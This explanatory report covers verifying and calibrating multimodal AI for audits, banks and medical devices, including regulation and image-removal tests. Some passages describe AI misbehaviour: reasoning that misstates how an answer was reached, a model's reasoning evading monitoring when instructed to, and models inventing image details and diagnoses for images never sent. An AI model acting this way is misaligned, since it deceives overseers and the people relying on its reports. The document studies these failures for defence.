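# Verifying and Calibrating Multimodal AI Reasoning for Regulated and Audited Uses

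## What multimodal reasoning is, and what it means to verify and calibrate it

Multimodal reasoning means drawing a conclusion from more than one kind of material, such as a scanned form and a typed question about it. A multimodal model is an AI model that accepts several kinds of input, such as text with images, audio or video. Most research on whether people can rely on such models concerns vision-language models, which take images and text.

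An audit firm, a hospital or a bank may have to show an outsider, perhaps years later, how it reached a conclusion and how often such conclusions are wrong. Verifying an answer means checking it and the steps leading to it against the evidence it is supposed to rest on. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

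### From picture to answer

A language model computes with lists of numbers, called vectors. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a vector for each, and calculates from the whole sequence which token is likely to come next. A picture must also be converted into vectors before the model can process it.

*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an introduction to vision-language models, describes the common design, in which the software first cuts the image into square patches of, say, 16 by 16 pixels. Commercial systems differ in the details. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* counts a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels as 32 rows of 32 patches. A neural network called the visual encoder turns each patch into a vector and mixes information among the patches, so the vector for the left half of a digit also includes some information about the right half. A smaller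 network, the projector, then converts these vectors into the format the language model uses for words. In the typical architecture, which *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) describes, the converted patches go before the user's instruction, and the language model processes both as one sequence.

*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) gives the same path in symbols. The encoder *E* maps an image *x* to patch vectors, *V = E(x)*. The projector *P* maps each vector separately, *Z = P(V)*. The language model receives the sequence [*Z* ; emb(*q*)], where emb(*q*) stands for the vectors of the question *q*, and processes the image vectors just as it processes text. The researchers trained only the projector, which shows that a language model built for text can take in pictures through a fairly thin adapter.

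Some of the eleven open models that Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) analyzed in *Believing Is Seeing* use other architectures. Fuyu-8B has no encoder and projects raw patches straight into the language model. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision keeps the image outside the text sequence and draws on it through separate connections called cross-attention. In all eleven, the evidence from the image reached the position where the model forms its answer between 53% and 74% of the way through the layers. None of these designs forces the model to use that evidence in its answer. The next token depends on the patches, the question, and what the model learned in training about how such questions are usually answered, and any of these can have the most influence.

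Small print can vanish before the encoder even starts. Anthropic's developer documentation gives two limits for the standard tier of its Claude models: neither side of an image may exceed 1,568 pixels, and the grid of 28-pixel squares that covers it may not have more than 1,568 squares. The system shrinks anything larger. An A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch measures 2,480 by 3,508 pixels. Under those limits it comes down to roughly 924 by 1,307, and a printed digit two millimetres high goes from about 24 pixels to about 9. (The high-resolution tier leaves it about 15.)

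Most current models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning in words, before they answer. Each new token depends on the image and on the tokens already written, so if the model misreads a date in the first line, later lines build on that error. Some newer models can also crop or enlarge part of an image while they reason and take in the result as new input, which can recover detail lost when the image was shrunk. Others use outside tools. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra counted better with tools, first pointing to each object and then counting them. Such tool use could improve results while adding 4% to 20% to running costs.

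A system may reduce long recordings further. Microsoft's *MMCTAgent*, which answers questions about long videos, transcribes the soundtrack, keeps representative frames, and searches both for information relevant to the question.

### A delivery note dated 3 January

Suppose a company's financial year ends on 31 December, and an auditor is checking whether a sale recorded in December belongs in that month. Auditors call this a cut-off test. The invoice is dated 29 December, but under the contract the goods pass to the customer on delivery, so the accounting rule puts the sale in the month of delivery. The scanned delivery note on file is stamped 3 January, so the sale belongs in January and in the next year's accounts.

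To do this test, a model has to read the stamp (perception) and apply the rule (reasoning). A perception error is a misreading of the input, while a reasoning error is a wrong conclusion from a correct reading. The two can combine in ways that are not obvious from the final answer.

| Date the model reads | Rule the model applies | Month it gives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 January | Delivery decides | January | Right |
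| 3 December | Delivery decides | December | Wrong, through a perception error |
| 3 January | Invoice date decides | December | Wrong, through a reasoning error |
| 8 January | Delivery decides | January | Right, despite a perception error |
| 3 December | Payment date decides, 30 days after delivery | January | Right, despite both errors |

A test that scores only final answers counts the last two cases as successes. But the model that misread 3 as 8 has put a false date into the audit file, and the model with the payment rule was right only by luck. Given a delivery dated 20 November, it will put a November sale in December even if it reads the date correctly.

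The two kinds of error are not always easy to tell apart. If a stamp reads 03/01, meaning 3 January, and the model takes it as 1 March, in the American order, it has read every character correctly but still got the date wrong. This is probably best classed as a reasoning error, though two people labelling errors could easily disagree.

Tests have begun to measure both abilities on ordinary business documents. One test from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, uses 1,500 résumés, receipts, invoices and research papers, each with facts to extract and decisions to make.

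### How good current models are

A leading model would probably seldom misread that stamp if the scan is clean. In September 2026 Rasheed and colleagues ran six frontier models on 55 benchmarks and compared their scores with the human scores that the benchmarks' makers had reported. GPT-6 Astra scored 98.1 on recognising text in images, compared with 98.0 for people. All six models beat the human score of 89.3 on documents and charts, and Astra scored 92.8.

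Progress has also been quick. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding the right button or field in screenshots of professional software, up from 76.9% for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On transcribing the scores of string quartets, the figure rose from 0.19 to 0.84 out of 1. *谷歌推出了个“做题家”* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 字母榜, relays Google's figure of 91.7% for Gemini 4 Argon on LVBench, a long-video benchmark. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists vision among the improvements in its November models.

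The models are weaker than people on particular tasks. In the tests by Rasheed and colleagues, Astra scored 82.7 on counting objects, where people scored 94.0, and 77.0 on visual recognition, where people scored 98.9. On microscope and pathology images, the best model scored 23.8, a specialised program 57.1 and people 82.0. The models could often find the cell nuclei but not tell one type from another, even though they did well on medical questions in general.

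The main problem with the delivery note is therefore that errors are hard to spot, even when accuracy is high. A model that reads 98% of stamps correctly would still misread about 200 in a batch of 10,000 notes, and its prose would be as fluent for those 200 as for the rest. Whoever signs off on the batch needs a way to find the errors, or at least a reliable estimate of how many there are.

### Four questions about one answer

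Suppose the model returns "January", a confidence of 95%, and a paragraph of reasoning that cites the stamp. One question is whether the answer is right, which the auditor needs independent evidence to settle, such as the carrier's own delivery record. Most benchmarks test this, but a correct answer doesn't settle the other three questions.

Grounding is the degree to which an output depends on what the image or other input contains. A model might answer "January" without being given a delivery note, because an auditor's question about a late-December sale suggests that something is wrong. One way to test for grounding is to ask again without the image. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* pairs each run that includes images with a "blind" run that uses the same model and text.

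A model may also answer from expectation when the image it has been given shows something else. Vankadaru and DuTell tested this with pictures that contradicted what the words alone would suggest, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. The eleven open models they tested, all fairly small, followed the expectation over the picture in 18% to 36% of cases in the main set. The pictures were chosen to be odd, so these rates are weak evidence of how often models would make this error on ordinary paperwork. The error still matters for cut-off testing, which looks for odd documents, such as a page stamped January in a file where every other page points to December.

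Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning matches the input and the process that produced the answer. The paragraph may cite the stamp when the answer came from an email elsewhere in the file that mentioned a late truck. The answer would be right and the cited date would be on the note, but the account of how the model reached the answer would be false. An auditor who relied on that account would expect the model to handle the next file, even though it has no such email. Better models are not necessarily easier to check for faithfulness. OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests where the model was instructed to evade monitoring, and attributed this partly to Astra's ability to solve problems in fewer written steps.

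No one can tell from a single answer whether the 95% confidence matches the model's accuracy. If the model attaches 95% to 400 answers and 380 are right, the figure is accurate; if only 320 are right, it overstates the model's reliability by 15 points. *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) measured this gap on thirteen benchmarks for Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model. Before any special training, the model got 52% of the answers right on average, and the typical gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy was 42 percentage points.

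Xiao and colleagues object that a single confidence score, such as the 95%, mixes doubt about the image with doubt about the inference, and they train models to state a separate confidence for each. Separate scores would help an auditor decide whether to recheck the scan because the stamp is in doubt or the contract because the rule is.

A model can be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone find its errors. If it assigns 90% confidence to every answer and is right nine times in ten, its confidence is accurate overall but doesn't distinguish the wrong answers from the right ones. Finding the errors then requires verifying answers individually. When confidence does separate likely errors from safe answers, reviewers can use it to decide what to check first. They also need checked answers to assess whether the model's confidence is reliable.

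### Why text is easier to check than an image

Suppose the model's reasoning quotes the contract as saying "goods pass to the customer on delivery." A program can search the contract for those words to check whether the quotation is genuine. The search takes almost no effort, and an outsider can repeat it years later with the same result. However, it does not prove that the clause supports the conclusion or that no other clause overrides it.

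The claim that the stamp reads 3 January can't be checked by matching text against the scan, because the scan contains only pixels. A person or another model has to look at the stamp again, and that second reading has its own error rate. Text-recognition software can produce a searchable transcript, but the transcript is already one reading of the page. If it has the date wrong, a claim that repeats the error will match it word for word. Recordings have the same problem, since a quotation can match the transcript of a call exactly even when the transcript gets the caller's words wrong.

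A second reader helps most when its mistakes differ from those of the first. Two models may agree on a wrong date if both are biased towards December because the rest of the file points to it. Even a careful auditor can overestimate how legible the date was to the model, because the original scan shows a crisp 3 at full size, while the model may have worked from a reduced copy in which the digit was nine pixels high. To judge whether the model could have read the date, the auditor would need the copy that the model received.

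## What regulators and auditors ask of such systems

Few rules mention vision-language models. The rules that apply to banks, auditors and makers of medical devices mostly require what was already expected of older tools: a measured error rate, a record of what the tool did, output a person can interpret, someone with the power to overrule the tool, and the same result when someone repeats the work.

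For a model that reads delivery notes, each of these requirements becomes a technical task. Measuring accuracy requires a set of notes whose correct dates someone has already established. A useful record links each answer to the image and the version of the model that produced it. To interpret the output, a reviewer needs to know where on the page the model found the date. Overseeing it requires access to the scan and the authority to reject the answer. Repeatability means that the same scan gives the same date next month, which isn't guaranteed because language models usually pick their words partly at random and vendors keep updating them. The rules differ in how much of this they spell out, and most let the firm set the numbers.

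### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies most of its technical requirements to systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, and Annex I covers AI built into products that EU law already regulates. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives credit scoring and the sorting of job applications as examples of high-risk uses, and robot-assisted surgery as an example of a product. An auditor's tool for reading delivery notes is on neither list. But a company that sold the same model as part of a credit-scoring system would have to meet all the requirements below.

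The European Commission publishes these duties as *Article 12*, *Article 13*, *Article 14* and *Article 15*. The duties fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system.

Article 12 requires that the system be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can spot new risks or substantial changes and monitor how it works. The Act sets minimum contents for these logs only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified it. There is no such list for credit scoring, so Article 12 doesn't settle whether a lender's log must keep the reduced copy of a payslip that the model received.

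Under Article 13 of the EU AI Act, deployers must be able to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must give the accuracy the provider found in testing, the metrics it used, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy, such as low resolution for a model that reads scans. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe what the system can provide to explain its output. The Act doesn't require the system to provide a chain of thought, faithful or not.

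Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves oddly, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They should also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A provider could meet much of this with good screen design, but an override button is of little use to a reviewer who can't see the payslip that the extracted figure came from.

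Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" but sets no minimum figure. It also requires consistent performance over the system's lifetime. The provider must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics, and must protect the system against attacks, including images altered to make the model misread them. *Recital 74*, part of the Act's own explanation and reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, ties the appropriate level to the system's intended purpose and the general state of the art.

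A provider can make a system look more accurate by its choice of metric. Suppose a model reads 99.5% of characters correctly and a date has eight characters. If the errors are independent, the model gets the whole date right only about 96% of the time (0.995⁸). The provider could truthfully declare 99.5% character accuracy for a tool that misreads about one date in 25. Consistent performance is also a weaker requirement than repeatability, since a model could score 98% every month and get a different 2% wrong each time.

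None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both. Lawmakers postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and a way for the EU to gain time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems.

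If one unit of a given type and model is lawfully on the market before the relevant date, the provider can keep selling that system afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. For software built on another company's language model, it isn't obvious whether swapping in a newer model counts as a significant change of design. The swap could change which payslips the system misreads even if every screen stays the same.

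The duties may also be lighter for some products. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where other EU product law already gives equivalent protection, and in those cases it may limit how Articles 9 to 15, among others, apply.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write harmonised standards, which are supposed to turn a word like "appropriate" into criteria a provider can test against. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews each standard and, if it accurately reflects the law, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard complies with the requirements it covers.

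Progress has been slow. EN 18286, on quality management, reached that stage on 14 October 2026, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. It concerns how a provider organises its work and doesn't set how accurately a model should perform tasks such as reading a payslip. The more relevant draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), described it as still under development in December 2025. The responsible committee has published 18 documents and has 35 in preparation, according to a fact sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. Outsiders also have trouble following the work. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how the standards are developed.

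### Validation in US banks

American bank supervisors have well-developed guidance on validating models, but it excludes generative AI. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, with a new letter, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

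Validation there has three components, which are easiest to see with a model that estimates how likely a borrower is to default:

- **Conceptual soundness.** Reviewers examine the design, the assumptions, the choice of data and the tests run during development. Where theory is of little help, the agencies suggest that comparing the model with other models, or using measures of interpretability, may be more practical.
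- **Outcomes analysis.** The bank compares the estimates with what happened. If the model gave a thousand borrowers a 5% chance of default, about 50 of them should have defaulted.
- **Ongoing monitoring.** The bank keeps checking as its products, clients and market conditions change.

The example under outcomes analysis is effectively a calibration check, though the agencies don't call it that and don't prescribe that or any other measure. They also expect "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts independent enough to be objective and with enough standing in the bank to get things changed. Validation normally comes before first use. It extends to models bought from vendors, even when the vendor won't reveal the code or data.

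All this would apply quite well to a model that reads documents. But a footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out several steps with some autonomy) from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a conventional neural network that estimates a house's value from photographs, but not a generative model that does the same.

The agencies still expect banks to control the tools that the guidance excludes, and to determine the right controls through their own risk management. The guidance isn't binding even for the models it covers. Supervisors won't criticize a bank solely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe or unsound practices. Banks have no agreed standard for assessing the excluded tools, so they have to decide for themselves what counts as an outcome when the output is a paragraph, whether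 a chain of thought is any evidence of sound design, and how much to retest when a vendor changes the model.

Some generative AI comes back into scope indirectly, as when a vision-language model reads incomes from scanned payslips and passes them to a conventional credit model. The credit model is in scope, and the agencies treat the quality of its inputs as part of its risk, so anyone validating it has good reason to ask how often the vision-language model misreads an income.

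The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the letter, that the agencies would "in the near future" issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI. Such a request gathers comments but sets no standard, so it could not fill the gap on its own.

### What the UK audit regulator expects

In March 2026, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, published its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* for the central teams in audit firms that build AI tools and write the methods for using them. The guidance divides the risks to audit quality into three kinds. The output may be deficient. An auditor may misuse sound output, for instance by mistaking a summary of a contract's lease clauses for a summary of the whole contract. Or the firm's method may fall short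 of auditing standards even when the tool works and staff use it as instructed.

Most of the guidance is about deficient output. The FRC lists five ways a language model can go wrong: it can invent information, omit it, distort it, reason badly, or contradict itself or its earlier answers without justification. Other parts of the system can fail too, and small errors can grow as one component passes its output to the next. People can also cause errors by supplying a vague instruction or an outdated memo.

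The list has no specific category for a generative model that misreads a scan. The FRC uses "generative AI" to mean models that work on text, and it mentions text recognition only as a separate component that feeds them. The guidance covers the error if such a component reads 3 January as 8 January, but if a vision-language model makes the same mistake, the nearest category is probably "distortion", which the FRC defines as misrepresenting the meaning, emphasis or implications of information. A firm that built its tests from the five categories could easily forget to test whether the model reads stamped dates correctly.

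Mitigation also begins with design. A firm can split a task into smaller steps, have a second model review the first, leave arithmetic to a calculator, and require a source for every claim. The firm then certifies the tool, approving it for a particular use. Audit firms usually can't inspect a commercial model's training data or internal logic, so they may have to rely more on testing its output. The FRC suggests testing normal cases, edge cases, a diverse range of cases, and known weaknesses such as overconfidence. A firm may need to recertify the tool after an update or before using it for something else.

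The other mitigations are staff training and human review, and a firm can trade one kind against another. If a tool does well in testing and staff know how to use it, reviewers may be able to check less. If auditors write their own prompts, central testing is a weaker guide to how the tool will perform, so they may need to check more. The FRC also suggests showing auditors the chain of thought, with references to the information considered, to help them interpret output correctly. With scans, this will help only if the chain of thought accurately reflects how the model reached its output.

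All this should give the auditor "appropriate confidence" in the quality of the output, which is separate from any confidence score the model attaches to its answer. The appropriate level depends on how the firm will use the output, and the FRC leaves both the level and the way of reaching it to professional judgement. The FRC does not require perfection. An audit aims to reduce the risk of a wrong opinion to an acceptably low level, so a firm may accept more errors from an AI tool if the procedure as a whole still leaves less risk than the alternatives.

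I think that position is sensible for the delivery notes, because a model that reads all 10,000 of them and gets 200 wrong might still find more misdated sales than an auditor who reads 50 perfectly.

The FRC also cautions that output covering every item may give the auditor less information about each one than traditional testing would, and that the firm's method must not overstate how persuasive that output is.

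### A worked example: choosing which contracts to test

Auditors often test a sample of contracts to see whether a company has recorded its revenue correctly. In one of the FRC's two worked examples, an imaginary audit firm uses AI to pick the riskier contracts.

The software cuts the contracts into indexed sections so that the model can cite them. The model then extracts passages that may indicate risk. Some indicators are clear-cut, such as a refund clause or a contract longer than a set limit. Others need evaluation, such as whether control of the goods passes to the customer over time, and the model gets a separate prompt for each of these. A calculator combines the results into a risk score. Every contract that scores above a threshold goes into the sample, which the auditor tests in the usual way.

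The threshold strongly affects how many contracts the tool selects and how many of the higher-risk ones it catches. Suppose 40 of 400 contracts are higher-risk. With a high threshold, the tool might select 50 contracts and catch 30 of the 40. With a lower one, it might select 90 and catch 36. The firm first decides how much assurance it needs from this procedure, given its other work on revenue, and then how good the selection must be to provide it. The FRC gives no figures for any of these steps.

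Nobody reviews how the tool classifies each contract, so the FRC reasons that performance in testing is a good proxy for performance in use. That holds only if the test contracts resemble the client's. A firm that tested on clean digital files would learn little about how the tool performs on faded scans.

The model is also supposed to refer a question to a person when it is uncertain how to extract or evaluate something, and the firm tests this with deliberately ambiguous contracts. These tests show whether the model flags clauses that a careful reader would find unclear, but not whether it flags seemingly clear clauses that it has misread. The safeguard depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong, and the small open model that Xiao and colleagues tested did badly at that before special training.

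In the other example, a model summarises board minutes, but the auditor still has to read the minutes. The FRC notes that the firm would have tolerated fewer errors from the tool if the auditor were not also reading them.

### US rules on audit evidence

The US standard on audit evidence, AS 1105 of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, applies regardless of the technology involved. Auditors need evidence that is sufficient in quantity and appropriate, meaning relevant and reliable. They need more of it when the risk is higher or the quality of the evidence is lower.

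AS 1105 is more specific about documents than the FRC's guidance. It treats evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company as more reliable than evidence from inside it, so the carrier's own delivery record would normally count for more than a note from the company's files. It also ranks original documents above digitised copies, whose reliability depends on the controls over the conversion. A model that reads a reduced copy of a scan adds another conversion, and an auditor could reasonably ask for controls over that too, though the standard wasn't written for vision-language models.

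The two approaches are compatible. The FRC describes how a firm might come to trust a tool, while AS 1105 describes the qualities evidence must have, whether a person or a tool read it. Both leave the acceptable error rate to judgement.

### Medical devices

In the United States, software that analyses medical images generally counts as a medical device, even if a doctor makes the final decision. A 2016 law exempted some clinical decision support software from Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversight, but not software that analyses images.

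Most AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. In draft guidance of January 2025, the FDA recommended testing AI devices on data separate from the development data and representative of the intended patients, with results for relevant subgroups as well as overall. Manufacturers can also ask the FDA to authorise changes in advance by submitting a plan that lists the changes and explains how they will test each one. This suits software they expect to retrain.

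In November 2026 the FDA gave a breakthrough designation to software that drafts radiology reports. The designation is for devices that could improve the treatment or diagnosis of life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions, and it gives the manufacturer closer contact with FDA staff and priority in review. It does not permit sale or certify an error rate, so the manufacturer still has to make its case for the device. That is harder for software that drafts reports than for software that answers one yes-or-no question, because a report can contain many findings and can also leave one out.

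FDA clearance doesn't imply that a device went through a clinical trial. A review of 1,357 FDA-cleared AI devices linked only 34 of them, or 2.5%, to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward from enrolment. The other devices may have done well on stored images, and some may have been through unregistered trials. Stored images can show how often software is right, but they are much weaker evidence of how often a busy radiologist will catch its mistakes.

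### Thresholds and calibration

| Rule or guidance | Who decides what accuracy is enough | Calibration measure required |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | The provider, which must declare its accuracy and metrics | None |
| SR 26-2 (excludes generative AI) | The bank | None, though outcomes analysis can include one |
| FRC guidance | The audit firm | None |
| AS 1105 | The auditor | None |
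| FDA device review | The manufacturer proposes and the FDA reviews, device by device | No general one |

None of these sets a general minimum accuracy for AI systems or a maximum gap between stated confidence and accuracy. Their firm numbers concern other things, such as the AI Act's requirement that two people normally confirm a biometric identification. A single figure would make little sense for such different uses, since an error rate that is harmless when choosing contracts to test could be dangerous in a radiology report.

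Calibration should mean the same thing in a bank as in a hospital, with answers given 95% confidence being correct about 95% of the time. The rules come closest to addressing it in SR 26-2's comparison of estimates with outcomes and the FRC's advice to test for overconfidence. A provider could declare its system's accuracy in full compliance with Article 15 without reporting whether the confidence shown beside each answer is well calibrated. An audit firm that wants to use that confidence to decide which delivery notes to recheck will have to set its own calibration requirement.

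## Testing whether an answer depends on the image

Before an audit firm relies on a model's confidence in a date, it needs to know whether the date came from the scan. It can check with the image-removal test, which means repeating the question with the image missing, blank or swapped to see whether the answer changes.

### What each version of the test can show

Suppose the question is "In which month did Harlow Ltd receive the goods on invoice 4417?" and the correct delivery note is stamped 3 January.

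| What the model receives | Good response | What a bad response reveals |
|---|---|---|
| No image | Ask for the delivery note | The model doesn't notice a failed upload |
| A blank page | Point out that the page is blank | The model answers with nothing to read |
| A chest X-ray | Point out that this isn't a delivery note | The model doesn't check what kind of image it has |
| Another customer's delivery note | Point out that the note is for a different sale | The model doesn't check that the document fits the question |
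| The right note with its stamp altered to 28 December | "December" | The answer doesn't follow the evidence |

Removing the image takes one line of code, so it is the most common version of the test. It shows how well a model can answer from the text alone, and whether it reports that the image is missing. Altering the stamp tests grounding more directly, because the right answer changes while the text stays the same. It also takes more work, because someone has to make a convincing image and establish the new answer.

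### Descriptions of images that nobody sent

The best-known results come from *Mirage*, in which Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford (2026) wrote 200 questions about images and sent them to models with no image attached. The question set, Phantom-0, has ten questions in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, licence plates, handwriting, birds and circuit diagrams. The prompts did not mention that the image was missing.

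Without receiving an image, the models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro reported the text of a Texas licence plate and a count of ninety-eight people in a crowd. Asked about tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 identified kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified heart muscle, and each gave anatomical details in support. The researchers use the term mirage reasoning for cases where a model describes an image it never received and reasons from it with no sign of doubt.

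The mirage rate depends heavily on the prompt. Evaluators often tell models to base their statements on the visual evidence, because this improves scores when there is an image. With that instruction and no image, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. Models produced mirages less often in the vendors' chat apps than through the programming interfaces that businesses build on, but adding a line such as "Number of attachments: 1" raised the apps to similar rates. A document system that added such a line to every request, even when the upload failed, would recreate this problem.

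Gemini 3 Pro tended to diagnose disease when asked about medical images that did not exist. Asadi and colleagues asked it to describe and diagnose a skin mole, a heart tracing, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide, 200 times each, without supplying any images. "Normal" and "no diagnosis" were among the most frequent single results, but diseases together clearly outnumbered them, and heart attack, melanoma and carcinoma were among the most common. The researchers told the model that an image was attached and asked for a final diagnosis, so the results show what it invents when software wrongly indicates that an image is present. They are weak evidence of how often a patient who forgot to attach a photograph would get a false diagnosis.

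### High scores without images

Mirages are harder to catch because the answers are often correct. Asadi and colleagues ran GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six benchmarks, with and without images. Three were general (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME), and three were medical or biological (VQA-RAD on radiology, MicroVQA on microscopy and MedXpertQA-MM on clinical cases). Without images, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with images. On individual benchmarks they kept 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end.

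The researchers call this ratio the mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images

A model that gets 60% right with images and 45% without has a mirage score of 45 ÷ 60, or 0.75.

Part of that score is luck, so it doesn't mean that three quarters of the model's performance came from the text. On questions with five options, random guessing gets 20% right, so a model that learned nothing from the text would still have a mirage score of 20 ÷ 60, or 0.33. Subtracting the chance level from both accuracies is one way to correct for this. With five options, the corrected score is (45 − 20) ÷ (60 − 20), or about 0.63. With four, it is about 0.57. On yes/no questions, 45% is below the 50% expected from guessing, so the text hasn't visibly helped. All 430 VQA-RAD questions in the Stanford study were yes/no, so a high mirage score there means less than it would on questions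 with more options.

The average also hides large differences between models. On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 answered 44% of questions correctly without images (456 of 1,042) and 61.5% with them, for a mirage score of 0.71. Gemini 3 Pro answered 32% correctly without images (335 of 1,042) and 68.8% with them, for a score of 0.47. Images therefore added about 37 points to Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy, more than the 32 points it achieved from text alone. This conflicts with the researchers' broader claim that text contributed more than the image for every model on every benchmark, perhaps because the counts come from a separate run.

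A more basic limit is that a model that succeeds without an image may still use the image when it has one. If the audit file contains both the stamped note and an email about a late truck, the model might use the email when the note is missing and the stamp when the note is there. Asadi and colleagues accept this and don't claim that models never use images. They argue that you can't tell from a benchmark score whether a model used the image or didn't need it. The mirage score is probably best understood as a measure of the questions, based on how many of them a given model can answer without the image.

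One of their experiments supports that reading. They took a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, small by current standards, and trained it on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions it beat all the frontier models in the comparison, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. Since the model couldn't see the images, its correct answers came from patterns in the questions and answer options. The comparison with radiologists wasn't entirely fair, because they hadn't practised on 100,000 questions written in the same way. Still, if a model can get the top score without images, a high score on this benchmark is poor evidence that a model can read X-rays.

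Benchmark makers often look for questions that can be answered without the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. This is a weak filter. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks tested when the prompt told it to guess than when the image was silently removed. Across the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, it scored higher with silent removal in 23 and lower in five. Asadi and colleagues infer that when the model behaves as though an image were present, it draws on patterns it doesn't use when openly guessing. Being told to guess may also make the model reason less carefully, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

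### Cleaning a benchmark

B-Clean removes the compromised questions from an existing benchmark. Each model in the comparison first answers every question without images. The evaluator removes any question that at least one model gets right, and the models then answer the rest with images. The evaluator can also train a text-only model on the discarded questions and remove any remaining questions that model can answer.

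Asadi and colleagues cleaned three benchmarks this way for three models, without the optional step:

| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | GPT-5.1 accuracy | Gemini 3 Pro accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 | 428 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 | 514 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 1,042 | 240 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

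The order of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks, so the original rankings partly reflected skill at answering without images.

However, B-Clean removes many questions because of lucky guesses. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). B-Clean also leaves each model with only questions it got wrong without the image. This is probably why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random guessing. If the model sometimes repeats its wrong answer when given the image, cleaning will have selected for those failures. The cleaned scores are useful for comparing the models that took part, the only use the researchers recommend, but they understate how well each model uses images overall.

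### Earlier tests on medical questions

Researchers at Microsoft had found much the same pattern six months before in *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025). They removed the images from two sets of diagnostic questions, NEJM and JAMA, in which each question pairs a short case history with one or more medical images. They also picked out 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Random guessing would get 20% of those right.

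| Model | NEJM, with → without | JAMA, with → without | 175 image-dependent questions, with → without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% → 67.6% | 86.6% → 82.9% | 66.3% → 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% → 65.0% | 84.8% → 74.9% | 67.4% → 37.1% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80.9% → 67.0% | 84.8% → 82.7% | 61.7% → 37.7% |

On the 175 questions, GPT-5's mirage score is 0.57, or 0.38 after correcting for chance. So the image mattered a good deal, but the model also got useful information from questions that were supposed to contain no clues to the answer.

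Much of that help came from the answer options. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's accuracy without images fell from 37.7% to 20%, the chance level. With images, it rose from 66.3% to 90.9% because the wrong options were easy to rule out. The fall to 20% is arguably evidence against simple memorisation, since a memorised answer should have stood out even more among unfamiliar options. The model had apparently learned which answer tends to be right when it appears with particular alternatives.

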